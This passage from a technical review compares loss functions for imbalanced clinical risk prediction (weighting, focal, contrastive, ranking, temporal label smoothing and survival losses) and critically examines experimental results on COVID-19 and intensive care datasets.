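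SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones, also breaks this condition. It changes the distribution of predictors among positives as well as the event rate, so the exact correction does not apply (Liu, 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*).

The correction also leaves the model's other errors in place, as Phelps and colleagues warn. Suppose a network trained on balanced data produces logits that are twice as large as they should be. After the shift, the network predicts a risk of 22% for patients whose true risk is 5%, and 0.04% for those whose true risk is 0.2%.

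Weighting and resampling can both raise recall at a cutoff of 50%, but so can lowering the cutoff of an ordinary model. The weighted output $q$ exceeds 50% when $wp>1-p$, that is, when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+w}$$

With $w=99$, a 50% cutoff after weighting flags the same patients as a 1% cutoff before weighting. For the model with an AUROC of 0.80 in the previous section, either cutoff flags 72% of positives and 28% of negatives.

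A cutoff of $1/(1+w)$ is right if missing a positive is $w$ times as bad as a false alert. A weight of 99 therefore implies that the hospital would accept up to 99 false alerts for each true one. If it would accept only 9, the weight should be 9, whatever the event rate. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then using the relative harm of the two errors to choose a cutoff for the estimated probabilities. The hospital can then revise its estimate of that harm without training a new model.

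The justification for setting $w$ to the number of negatives per positive is that the 50% cutoff then maximizes balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proves that, under mild conditions, moving the threshold and balancing the loss both reach this maximum as the amount of data grows. But balanced accuracy gives recall and specificity equal importance, which is rarely what a hospital wants.

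### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment has the same goal and comes from image recognition, where researchers often test on equal numbers of images from each class. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) describes one version that is applied after training and another that changes the loss.

After training with cross-entropy, the method subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from that class's logit. With two classes, this is the same as subtracting the log-odds of the event rate from a single logit, so our hospital would add 4.6 to every patient's logit. The adjusted logit gives the risk the patient would have if half of all patients had the event. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that this risk is correct only if the original risks were correct.

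The training version adds the log-odds of the event rate to the network's output before computing cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CE}\left(y,\ \sigma\!\left(z+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The $z$ that minimizes the expected loss is the logit for a balanced population, and adding the constant back before applying $\sigma$ gives the true risk. For a single outcome, this is equivalent to starting the output bias at −4.6 and removing that constant after training. The method should not change how the network ranks patients, and there is little reason to use it when the aim is to estimate risk.

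### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each patient by a power of the error:

$$-\left[\,y\,(1-q)^{\gamma}\ln q+(1-y)\,q^{\gamma}\ln(1-q)\,\right]$$

The focusing parameter $\gamma$ is often set to 2. Focal loss then multiplies the cross-entropy of a negative with a predicted risk of 1% by 0.0001, and that of a positive with the same predicted risk by 0.98. This is meant to stop thousands of easy negatives from dominating the training.

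Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any $\gamma$ above zero. With two classes, it is enough to look at the slope of the expected loss at the true risk. Define

$$\varphi(v)=(1-v)^{\gamma}-\gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\ln v$$

The slope at $q=p$ is $\varphi(1-p)-\varphi(p)$. Cross-entropy has $\gamma=0$, so $\varphi$ is always 1 and the slope is zero. With $\gamma=2$ and a true risk of 1%, the slope is 0.0003 − 1.0713, or about −1.07, so the network can lower its loss by predicting more than 1%. Out of every 100 patients, a higher prediction adds little loss on the 99 negatives and removes much more on the one positive. The expected loss falls from 0.045 at a prediction of 1% to a minimum of 0.017 at about 15%.

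| True risk | Output with class weight 99 | Output with focal loss, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 7% |
| 1% | 50% | 15% |
| 5% | 84% | 25% |
| 20% | 96% | 37% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

Focal loss moves every estimated risk towards 50% but never past it. An ideal network trained with focal loss therefore flags the same patients at a 50% cutoff as one trained with cross-entropy, and ranks patients in the same order. Any gain in ranking must come from how the network learns from limited data.

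Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derive a formula that recovers the true risk. For two classes it is

$$p=\frac{h(q)}{h(q)+h(1-q)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad h(v)=\frac{v}{\varphi(v)}$$

For an output of 15.4%, $h(q)$ is 0.128 and $h(1-q)$ is 12.6, so the risk is 1%. If the loss also multiplies the positives by a class weight $w$, one applies the formula first and then divides the resulting odds by $w$.

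With two classes and $\gamma=2$, there is a convenient shortcut. The true logit is about 2.7 times the output logit for all the risks in the table, so multiplying the logits by 2.7 gives nearly the same answer. (In a synthetic problem with three classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that a single multiplier left large errors.)

The same factor helps explain why focal loss sometimes improves calibration. Networks that memorize their training data produce logits that are too large, and focal loss makes them smaller. The two errors can cancel, but they are not guaranteed to.

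When they do cancel, the exact formula makes the risks worse. In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' experiments on images, the formula improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. It worked less well with larger networks and with less training data. A hospital with 70 positive training cases has little data to learn from, so it should check the corrected risks before using them.

### Contrastive loss

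The losses so far depend only on the patient's outcome and predicted risk. A contrastive loss also depends on the vectors the network uses to represent patients. Wanyan, Honarvar and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Critical Event Prediction in COVID-19 Patients*, used one to predict death, intubation and transfer to intensive care at five New York hospitals.

A recurrent network or RETAIN first turns the patient's record into a vector $v$. The model also learns a vector $c_1$ for the event and a vector $c_0$ for its absence. For each patient, training draws two others at random with the same outcome, whose vectors are $s_1$ and $s_2$, and one with the opposite outcome, whose vector is $d$. For a positive, the loss is

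$$-0.8\left[\ln\sigma(c_1\!\cdot v)+\ln\sigma(-c_0\!\cdot v)\right]-0.2\left[\ln\sigma(s_1\!\cdot v)+\ln\sigma(s_2\!\cdot v)+\ln\sigma(-d\cdot v)\right]$$

For a negative, $c_1$ and $c_0$ swap. The first bracket moves the patient's vector towards the vector for the patient's outcome and away from the other one. The second bracket moves the vectors of patients with the same outcome together and those of patients with different outcomes apart. The predicted risk is $\sigma(c_1\cdot v)$.

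Wanyan and colleagues chose their loss because cross-entropy may leave only a narrow margin between the classes. Comparing patients also uses each positive more often. In our hospital's training set, each of the 6,930 negatives is compared with a positive drawn from the 70 available, so an average positive appears in 99 such comparisons per epoch. It appears in about two more as the partner of another positive, whereas with cross-entropy it appears only once per epoch. Each comparison with a negative can help the network learn what distinguishes the two patients. But all the comparisons involve the same 70 positives, so anything unusual about those patients is also repeated.

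The first bracket is the sum of two cross-entropies, one for $c_1\cdot v$ and one for $-c_0\cdot v$, and is proper on its own. The second bracket breaks the link with the true risk, because its effect depends on how training draws the partners. Take a group of patients with identical records and a true risk of 5%, in a hospital where the event rate is 1%. The group's share of the positives is five times its share of all patients. Most of its members are negatives, and training draws an opposite partner for each of them from the positives. As a result, the loss pushes members of this group apart about twice as often as it pulls them together. Because their identical records give them identical vectors, the only way to reduce this part of the loss is to shorten the vector. That brings the logit closer to 0 and the predicted risk closer to 50%, unless $c_1$ grows to compensate.

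The output also has no separate bias term, so the average predicted risk may not match the event rate. No formula recovers the true risk from this model's output, so a hospital would have to fit a correction on separate data.

*SCEHR* (Zang and Wang, 2021) offers a more general version, which adds a contrastive term with an adjustable strength $\lambda$ to a form of cross-entropy. One of its two forms of cross-entropy matches the first bracket above. The other is ordinary cross-entropy with the logit $(c_1-c_0)\cdot v$, so with $\lambda=0$ the loss is strictly proper. For a patient $i$ in a batch, the contrastive term is

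$$-\frac{1}{n_i-1}\sum_{j}\ln\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(v_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $j$ runs over the other patients in the batch with the same outcome, $n_i$ is the number of patients with that outcome, including $i$, and $\tau$ controls how much the most similar patients dominate.

A positive therefore needs another positive in the same batch. At a 1% event rate, 13% of batches of 64 patients have two or more positives, compared with 96% of batches of 512. In small batches, a positive would often have no other positive to move towards. Wanyan and colleagues avoid this by drawing partners from all the training patients.

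### Ranking losses

A ranking loss tries to maximize AUROC or average precision directly. AUROC changes only when a positive and a negative swap places, so it gives training no gradient. The usual losses replace it with a smooth function of the difference in scores, averaged over all such pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{positives}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{negatives}}\phi(z_i-z_j)$$

*On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) lists several choices for $\phi$, including the exponential $e^{-t}$, the square $(1-t)^2$ and the hinge $\max(0,1-t)$. The hinge does not always lead to the best ranking, even with unlimited data.

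The loss depends only on the differences between patients' scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore cannot determine the level of the risks. AUROC determines even less, because any scores that rank patients by true risk reach the highest possible AUROC, whatever the event rate (*Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, 2025).

With the logistic function $\phi(t)=\ln(1+e^{-t})$, however, only one constant is missing. If exactly one of two patients had the event, the probability that it was patient $i$ is

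$$\frac{o_i}{o_i+o_j}=\sigma(\text{logit}\,p_i-\text{logit}\,p_j)$$

where $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the patients' odds. The loss is cross-entropy for the question of which patient it was, so the best score is the logit of the true risk plus an unknown constant. Patients with risks of 1% and 5% might score 0 and 1.65, or 10 and 11.65. The hospital can find the constant by shifting all the scores until the predicted risks add up to the number of events. With the exponential function, the differences in score are half as large, so one has to double the scores first.

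Cross-entropy's ideal output is the true risk, which already gives the best possible AUROC. A ranking loss can help only when the network cannot learn the true risk because the data are limited or the network is too simple. With a ranking loss, the network may then use its limited capacity to order patients rather than to get the size of the risks right. The difference may still be small. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) cites a proof that a class-balanced cross-entropy puts an upper limit on the ranking error, which suggests that minimizing weighted cross-entropy can approximately maximize AUROC.

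Like the contrastive term, a pairwise loss depends on which examples are in each batch. With a batch size of 64, 53% of batches have no positive, so they contain no pairs and the network learns nothing from them.

Average precision is the mean, over all positives, of the precision at each positive's rank:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{positives}}\frac{\text{positives ranked at or above } i}{\text{patients ranked at or above } i}$$

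Losses for average precision typically replace the counts in its formula with sums of sigmoids of score differences. The best ordering is again by true risk, but errors near the top of the ranking raise the loss far more than errors lower down. Only score differences matter, so the overall level of the risks is undetermined. The spread of the risks is also undetermined, because stretching all the scores leaves the ranking unchanged, and there is no exact correction.

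A small batch also distorts average precision. If one negative ranks above the only positive in a batch of 64, the precision at that positive is 50%. At the same relative position in the full training set, about 110 negatives would rank above it. The precision there would be at most 39%, which would require all 70 positives to rank that high.

### Losses that use time

A label for circulatory failure within 12 hours is the same whether the failure begins in ten minutes or in eleven hours. The record contains the time of onset, and several losses use it.

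Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, keep the formula for cross-entropy but replace the label of 0 or 1 with a number that rises as the event approaches. In their experiments, it rises from 0 at twice the prediction horizon to 1 at the event. If $s$ is the number of hours until the event and $h$ the horizon, their exponential version simplifies to

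$$\tilde y(s)=\frac{e^{-\gamma s}-e^{-2\gamma h}}{1-e^{-2\gamma h}}\qquad\text{for }0\le s\le 2h$$

The parameter $\gamma$ (unrelated to the one in focal loss) sets how quickly the label changes. With a 12-hour horizon and $\gamma=0.1$, the label is 0.90 one hour before the event, 0.50 at six hours, 0.23 at twelve and 0.08 at eighteen. Ordinary labels would be 1 in the twelve hours before the event and 0 earlier. Yèche and colleagues argue that the record contains little to distinguish a patient 11 hours from failure from one 13 hours from failure, so a sharp boundary mostly adds noise. Errors near the boundary also matter less than missing an event that is about to happen.

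The network then estimates the average smoothed label instead of the 12-hour risk. Suppose two patients each have a 20% chance of circulatory failure in the next 12 hours, but the failure would come in one hour for the first and in eleven hours for the second. The outputs are then 18% and 5%, and no formula can convert both back to 20% unless it includes the time of failure. The second patient may also rank below someone with a lower 12-hour risk, which makes sense for an alarm but not for ranking patients by 12-hour risk.

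Ordinary label smoothing, which ignores time, is easier to undo. It replaces the labels 0 and 1 with $\varepsilon/2$ and $1-\varepsilon/2$, so the ideal output is $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a true risk of 1% becomes 5.9%. Subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.9 gives the true risk.

The network can also predict the event over several horizons at once, such as 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, with the cross-entropies added together. Each horizon has its own output, whose ideal value is the true risk for that horizon, so the loss is strictly proper and needs no correction. A constraint in the network can ensure that the predicted risk never falls as the horizon gets longer. If all horizons share a single output, it estimates the average of their risks, which would be 2.5% for risks of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Yèche and colleagues show that using a single output is the same as temporal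 label smoothing with a label that rises in steps.

Survival models go further and use the hour of the event. The network outputs a hazard $\lambda_k$ for each future hour $k$, which is the probability that the event occurs in that hour if it has not occurred before. For a patient whose event comes in hour $k$, the loss is

$$-\ln\lambda_k-\sum_{j<k}\ln(1-\lambda_j)$$

For a patient who leaves after $m$ hours without the event, it is $-\sum_{j\le m}\ln(1-\lambda_j)$. Both are cross-entropies on hourly labels, so the ideal outputs are the true hazards. The risk over $h$ hours is

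$$p=1-\prod_{k=1}^{h}(1-\lambda_k)$$

A hazard of 0.1% in each of 12 hours gives a risk of 1.2%.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. Knowing in which of 12 hours the event occurred can add at most $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6 bits, for each positive. This extra information could help a hospital with few positives, but only if the records contain early signs of the timing, and it does not make up for having data on only 70 patients with the event.

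The survival loss also assumes that patients who leave have the same future risk as similar patients who stay. Doctors discharge patients because they are getting better, so the estimated risks can be too high unless the record captures that improvement. Death raises a similar problem when the outcome is intubation, because patients who die can no longer be intubated. Yèche and colleagues add that, in long stays, errors on distant events can dominate the loss even though the hospital only wants predictions for the next 12 hours.

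### The losses compared

The table describes the output of an ideal network with unlimited data. "Proper" means strictly proper for the risk in the hospital's own population.

| Loss or method | What the output estimates | Proper? | How to recover the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The risk | Yes | No correction needed |
| Class weighting by $w$ | The risk with its odds multiplied by $w$ | No | Subtract $\ln w$ from the logit |
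| Keeping a random share $\beta$ of negatives | The risk with its odds divided by $\beta$ | No | Add $\ln\beta$ to the logit |
| SMOTE | The risk in a partly artificial population | No | No exact formula |
| Logit adjustment | The risk at an event rate of 50% | No | Add the log-odds of the event rate to the logit |
| Focal loss | A risk closer to 50% | No | Apply $h(q)/(h(q)+h(1-q))$ |
| Contrastive loss with patient pairs | A score with no fixed relation to the risk | No | No exact formula |
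| Pairwise logistic ranking loss | The logit of the risk plus an unknown constant | No | Shift the scores to match the event rate |
| Average-precision loss | The order of the risks | No | No exact formula |
| Ordinary label smoothing | $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon/2$ | No | Subtract $\varepsilon/2$, then divide by $1-\varepsilon$ |
| Temporal label smoothing | The average smoothed label | No | No exact formula |
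| Several horizons, one output each | The risk for each horizon | Yes | No correction needed |
| Survival likelihood | The hazard in each hour | Yes, if leaving is unrelated to future risk | $1-\prod(1-\lambda_k)$ |

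## Experiments comparing losses on sequential patient records

With unlimited data, cross-entropy already leads to the best possible ranking, so another loss can help only by improving how networks learn from limited data. Only experiments can show whether it does, and their results so far conflict. Contrastive and focal losses greatly improved predictions for COVID-19 patients in New York, but class weighting and focal loss made predictions worse in two much larger intensive care datasets.

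### Contrastive loss at five New York hospitals

Wanyan and colleagues predicted death, intubation and transfer to intensive care, 24 or 48 hours ahead, from the records of COVID-19 patients at five hospitals of the Mount Sinai Health System. The inputs were 55 laboratory tests and eight vital signs, averaged over six-hour windows, plus age, gender, race and 12 chronic conditions. For each outcome, they trained an LSTM and RETAIN, each once with cross-entropy and once with the contrastive loss, and tested them by ten-fold cross-validation.

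For patients who had the event, the record stops 24 or 48 hours before it. The other patients have no event to count back from, so the study ended their records at random times, drawn to match the time from admission to the event among patients who had it. Each patient therefore has one label per outcome. A hospital would not know when a patient is exactly 24 hours from intubation, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model would work as a continuous alarm.

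Wanyan and colleagues then removed positive cases at random and repeated the comparison to simulate smaller hospitals and rarer outcomes. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the AUPRC.

| Window | Outcome | Event rate | LSTM, cross-entropy | LSTM, contrastive | RETAIN, cross-entropy | RETAIN, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 h | Death | 23% | 0.91, 0.82 | 0.91, 0.83 | 0.92, 0.82 | 0.92, 0.84 |
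| 24 h | Death | 7% | 0.83, 0.53 | 0.91, 0.62 | 0.86, 0.50 | 0.91, 0.59 |
| 24 h | Intubation | 10% | 0.83, 0.49 | 0.91, 0.56 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.91, 0.56 |
| 24 h | Intubation | 5% | 0.79, 0.35 | 0.88, 0.48 | 0.80, 0.35 | 0.88, 0.45 |
| 24 h | Intensive care | 17% | 0.83, 0.57 | 0.86, 0.62 | 0.81, 0.57 | 0.85, 0.59 |
| 24 h | Intensive care | 7% | 0.78, 0.41 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.43 | 0.85, 0.51 |
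| 48 h | Death | 23% | 0.90, 0.82 | 0.92, 0.82 | 0.92, 0.83 | 0.93, 0.84 |
| 48 h | Death | 7% | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.90, 0.53 | 0.91, 0.64 |
| 48 h | Intubation | 10% | 0.69, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.54 | 0.78, 0.39 | 0.93, 0.51 |
| 48 h | Intubation | 5% | 0.70, 0.34 | 0.83, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.31 | 0.85, 0.44 |
| 48 h | Intensive care | 17% | 0.80, 0.54 | 0.83, 0.60 | 0.81, 0.52 | 0.83, 0.59 |
| 48 h | Intensive care | 7% | 0.72, 0.38 | 0.82, 0.51 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.82, 0.50 |

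With all the positive cases included, the choice of loss made almost no difference to the prediction of death. After some were removed, the contrastive loss had the higher AUROC in every comparison, by 0.01 to 0.13, and Wanyan and colleagues conclude that its advantage grows with the imbalance. This holds for intensive care transfer and most of the death comparisons, but for intubation at 48 hours the advantage fell from 0.15–0.17 to 0.11–0.13.

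The cross-entropy networks for that task look poorly trained. With all the positives, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.79 and XGBoost 0.82, while the cross-entropy LSTM had only 0.69. With half of the positives removed, the LSTM had 0.70. XGBoost stayed at 0.82 after the removal, and the contrastive networks beat it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The simpler models are erratic on other tasks, though. For death at 24 hours, XGBoost fell from 0.83 to 0.65 when the event rate dropped to 7%, but for intubation it fell only from 0.78 to 0.77 at an even lower rate.

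The study also compared which inputs RETAIN relied on to predict death. When it was trained on all the positives, pulse oximetry (blood oxygen level) had an importance score of 0.26 with cross-entropy and 0.21 with the contrastive loss. After the removal, the scores were 0.09 and 0.35. Lactate and blood urea nitrogen showed the same pattern. Oxygen levels matter in COVID-19, so these scores support the view that the cross-entropy network had learned less from the remaining positives.

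Wanyan and colleagues reported the same cross-entropy scores in their preprint as in the journal version, but several of the contrastive scores were lower in the preprint. For example, RETAIN's AUROC for intubation at 24 hours with the contrastive loss was 0.88 in the preprint and 0.91 in the journal version. They also changed the weights in the loss. In the preprint, the label terms have a weight of 0.8 and the patient pairs 0.2, as in the formula in the previous section. In the journal version, the weights are 1 and 0.8, and they describe 0.8 as the best value for all models and tasks. The contrastive loss appears to have had a round of tuning that cross-entropy did not.

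### How much of the drop comes from the event rate

Because cross-validation used the reduced data, the test patients also had the lower event rate, which by itself lowers AUPRC. For death at 24 hours, the AUPRC of RETAIN with the contrastive loss fell from 0.84 to 0.59, while its AUROC barely changed (0.92 to 0.91). If scores are normally distributed, a model with an AUROC of 0.92 has an AUPRC of about 0.81 at a 23% event rate and 0.60 at 7%. So nearly the whole drop is what one would expect from the lower event rate, and the network ranked patients about as well as before.

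With cross-entropy, RETAIN's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86, a real decline in its ability to rank patients. Its AUPRC fell from 0.82 to 0.50, and the event rate explains roughly two thirds of that drop. But the decline in ranking was not consistent. At 48 hours, RETAIN with cross-entropy still had an AUROC of 0.90 after the removal, compared with 0.91 with the contrastive loss.

Removing positives lowers both the event rate and the number of positives, so we can't tell from the experiment which made cross-entropy perform worse. The number of positives left was also not tiny. A later study with the same first author had 5,712 COVID-19 patients, of whom 23% died. If the cohort is the same, the removal cut the number of deaths in the data from about 1,310 to about 330, which is still more than three times the number of positives at our hospital.

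The experiment included no baseline with a weighted or focal loss, so we do not know whether a simpler change to the loss would have done as well. Calibration results are also missing, which matters more for a contrastive loss than for most because no formula recovers the true risk from its output.

### Does cross-entropy need at least 5% positives?

Cross-entropy can detect both classes even when fewer than 5% of examples are positive. On MIMIC-III, where 2.1% of hours were positive, Yèche and colleagues trained a transformer with plain cross-entropy and got an AUPRC of 0.345, about 16 times the event rate. At a precision of 50%, the model found 28% of the positive hours. Wanyan and colleagues are therefore wrong to state as a general rule that cross-entropy needs at least 5% positives, which is why they kept the event rate at or above that level.

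Those hours came from the 8.3% of patients who died, so the network had plenty of positive patients. Its results rule out a minimum event rate, but there could still be a minimum number of positives.

The claim probably comes from classifying patients at a risk threshold of 50%. At that threshold, even a model that predicts risks correctly misses most of the patients who have a rare outcome. With an AUROC of 0.80, an event rate of 5% and normally distributed scores, it would flag only 3% of them.

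### Adding focal loss to the comparison

*Bootstrapping Your Own Positive Sample* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the focal loss baseline missing from the earlier study. Its recurrent network predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.873 when trained with cross-entropy, 0.931 with focal loss, and 0.949 with focal loss plus a contrastive term.

The contrastive term pulls each patient towards five others with the same outcome. Patients die of COVID-19 in different ways, and pulling them all together could erase useful differences. The study therefore also tried choosing the five partners among patients with similar internal representations, which reached 0.956, or with similar values on 34 laboratory tests, which reached 0.959.

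The study also varied the training set but kept the same test set of 1,713 patients. One series changed the number of patients at a constant event rate, and the other removed only positives. The table orders both series by number of positives, which we calculated from the published sizes and rates.

| Positives | Training patients | Event rate | Cross-entropy | Focal | Focal and contrastive, random partners | Focal and contrastive, partners with similar tests |
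|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3,099 | 1% | 0.693 | 0.849 | 0.929 | 0.940 |
| 92 | 399 | 23% | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.886 | 0.906 |
| 162 | 3,245 | 5% | 0.801 | 0.884 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| 230 | 999 | 23% | 0.845 | 0.916 | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| 345 | 3,445 | 10% | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.939 | 0.948 |
| 460 | 1,999 | 23% | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.949 |
| 547 | 3,645 | 15% | 0.841 | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
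| 690 | 2,999 | 23% | 0.876 | 0.934 | 0.947 | 0.953 |
| 769 | 3,845 | 20% | 0.847 | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.959 |
| 920 | 3,999 | 23% | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.954 |

With 31 positives, focal loss plus the contrastive term ranked patients about as well (0.929) as focal loss alone did with 769 (0.932). Taken at face value, this would mean that adding the contrastive term helped about as much as having 25 times as many positives.

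There are reasons to doubt the cross-entropy scores, which are much less steady than the focal loss scores. The cross-entropy AUROC fell from 0.876 with 690 positives to 0.847 with 769, although the second training set also had more negatives and almost the same event rate. It was 0.887 in the last row but 0.873 in the main experiment, which also trained on 70% of the patients. Nearly identical settings thus differ by 0.01 to 0.03, while the reported spreads are only 0.001 to 0.003. Those spreads cannot include the variation due to the choice of test patients, since the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.01 for about 390 deaths.

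Short training could produce this pattern. Wanyan and colleagues trained for six epochs in batches of 32, which is about 750 steps for the largest training set and fewer than 80 for the smallest. If the output bias starts at zero, cross-entropy first has to bring the average logit down to −4.6 at a 1% event rate. Focal loss with the usual focusing parameter of 2 only has to bring it to about −1.7, which leaves more steps for learning to rank. The two losses have the same ideal ranking, so a difference in what they estimate can't easily explain a gap of 0.05 with 920 positives. Starting the bias at the log-odds of the event rate and training for longer would show how much of the gap remains.

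This cannot fully explain the contrastive term's benefit, because the term also improved on focal loss after the same number of steps. With 92 positives, random partners raised the AUROC from 0.803 to 0.886. This result is the best evidence in these studies that comparing patients with each other helps when positives are few.

### Contrastive loss on public data

Zang and Wang tested their own contrastive losses on the MIMIC-III benchmark for predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. The training set had 14,681 stays, about 1,990 of which ended in death, and the test set had 3,236 stays. They compared plain cross-entropy, cross-entropy with the contrastive term, and two versions that also learn a separate vector for each outcome.

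| Network | Loss | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Cross-entropy | 0.854 | 0.483 |
| LSTM | Cross-entropy and contrastive term | 0.858 | 0.489 |
| LSTM | Two vectors (product form) and contrastive term | 0.860 | 0.504 |
| LSTM | Two vectors (ratio form) and contrastive term | 0.860 | 0.501 |
| ConCare | Cross-entropy | 0.864 | 0.500 |
| ConCare | Cross-entropy and contrastive term | 0.864 | 0.494 |
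| ConCare | Two vectors (product form) and contrastive term | 0.868 | 0.507 |
| ConCare | Two vectors (ratio form) and contrastive term | 0.868 | 0.508 |

ConCare is a larger network that combines GRUs with attention. The best gain for the LSTM is 0.006 in AUROC, and the standard error of each AUROC is 0.010. Even if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the gain is only about one standard error of the difference. The contrastive versions also had an extra setting to tune, the strength of the contrastive term. On the task of predicting 25 diagnoses at once, the average AUROC went from 0.772 to at most 0.775.

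Zang and Wang then removed positive cases from the training data to reduce their share to 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and left the test set unchanged. This is better than removing positives from both sets, because it keeps the event rate among test patients from affecting the scores. The contrastive losses had a higher AUROC at every level, and their lead was by far the largest at 0.1%.

That last training set has only about 13 positives among 12,708 patients, so the result depends heavily on which 13 remained. The contrastive term is very unlikely to explain the result, because it needs two positives in the same batch, and only 3% of batches of 256 have them. Even with batches of 1,024, the largest size in the study, only 28% do.

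Consistent with this, adding only the contrastive term to cross-entropy helped less than using the versions with two vectors. But the ratio form of the two-vector loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the logit $(c_1-c_0)\cdot v$, so it differs from plain cross-entropy only in how fast it learns. Adam moves $c_1$ and $c_0$ in opposite directions by about one learning rate each per step, so their difference changes twice as fast as a single vector would. The study used a learning rate of 0.001 for every loss, and a higher one for plain cross-entropy might have closed part of the gap.

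Neither follow-up study is an independent replication. *Bootstrapping Your Own Positive Sample* shares several authors with the Mount Sinai study, and Zang and Wang co-wrote that study's journal version. Both follow-up studies evaluate the losses with ranking and classification measures but not calibration.

### Eight objectives on intensive care data

Yèche and colleagues made the most careful comparison when they introduced temporal label smoothing. They compared eight training objectives using the same network for each task, a GRU for predicting circulatory failure within 12 hours in HiRID and a transformer for predicting death within 24 hours in MIMIC-III. They chose each network by its results with cross-entropy, which, if anything, favors cross-entropy. They then tuned the settings of every objective on validation data and trained each one ten times with different seeds.

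Besides AUPRC, the study measures recall at 50% precision, both for time points and for events. An event counts as detected if the model raises at least one alert in the hours before it.

| Objective | Circulatory failure: AUPRC | Recall, time points | Recall, events | Death: AUPRC | Recall, time points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.391 | 29.3% | 82.8% | 0.345 | 28.2% |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 0.393 | 29.9% | 83.8% | 0.345 | 27.7% |
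| Several horizons | 0.396 | 30.3% | 85.2% | 0.349 | 28.6% |
| Landmarking | 0.396 | 30.1% | 89.1% | 0.340 | 27.2% |
| Temporally consistent survival regression | 0.360 | 26.5% | 89.0% | 0.286 | 19.9% |
| Temporal label smoothing | 0.406 | 32.3% | 92.5% | 0.355 | 29.3% |

(Landmarking fits the survival likelihood from every time point onwards. Temporally consistent survival regression replaces the later labels with the model's own predictions, and its training was unstable on these long records.)

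Weighted cross-entropy and focal loss are the other two objectives. Their published scores equal those of cross-entropy because tuning selected a class weight of 1 and a focusing parameter of 0 on both datasets, which reduces both objectives to cross-entropy. Every other setting lowered AUPRC on the validation data, and stronger weighting lowered it more. The study reports these drops only as curves.

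Temporal label smoothing had the best score in every column. Its gain in AUPRC over cross-entropy is small, 0.015 for circulatory failure and 0.010 for death, but larger than the variation between seeds. The improvement in event detection is more impressive. Of the 2,045 episodes of circulatory failure in the test set, the model trained with temporal label smoothing missed 152 on average, against 303 for the network with several horizons. Temporal label smoothing detected the additional episodes 104 minutes ahead on average.

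Part of the gain may come simply from moving the label boundary closer to the event. Doing this with yes-or-no labels gave an AUPRC of 0.401 for circulatory failure, but it did not improve the AUPRC for death. On a third task, predicting the start of mechanical ventilation, temporal smoothing raised the recall of events from 64.2% to 67.8% but did not clearly change the AUPRC. For respiratory failure, where the labels were unreliable, the AUPRC was about 0.60 with cross-entropy, several horizons or temporal smoothing.

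### Why weighting and focal loss did worse

Yèche and colleagues attribute the harm from class weighting to the model finding more positives, which produces more false positives and lowers precision. This explanation is incomplete because AUPRC depends only on the ranking, and raising every logit by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Their precision-recall curves show a drop in precision at low recall, so the weighted networks must have placed more negative time points among the highest-ranked ones.

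A likelier explanation is that weighting changes how much each distinction reduces the loss. Suppose a network with limited capacity can learn to separate either time points with a 30% risk from those with a 60% risk, or time points with a 1% risk from those with a 4% risk. Under cross-entropy, the first distinction lowers the average loss in its group by 0.046 and the second by 0.005, a ratio of about nine. With positives weighted by 22, the number of negatives per positive in HiRID, the reductions are 0.099 and 0.074, a ratio of only 1.3. Weighting therefore lowers the relative benefit of separating the high-risk time points, on which AUPRC mostly depends. AUROC might not have suffered in the same way.

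Yèche and colleagues' explanation for focal loss is more convincing. Many of the difficult time points that focal loss emphasizes lie near the label boundary, 12 hours before circulatory failure. The labels there are mostly noise, so focal loss gives more weight to examples from which the network can learn nothing useful. The cross-entropy networks did have their lowest recall there. Temporal label smoothing instead reduces the emphasis on these time points by making their labels less certain. It was more accurate than cross-entropy close to the event and far from it, but slightly less accurate in between.

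### Records with hundreds of possible outcomes

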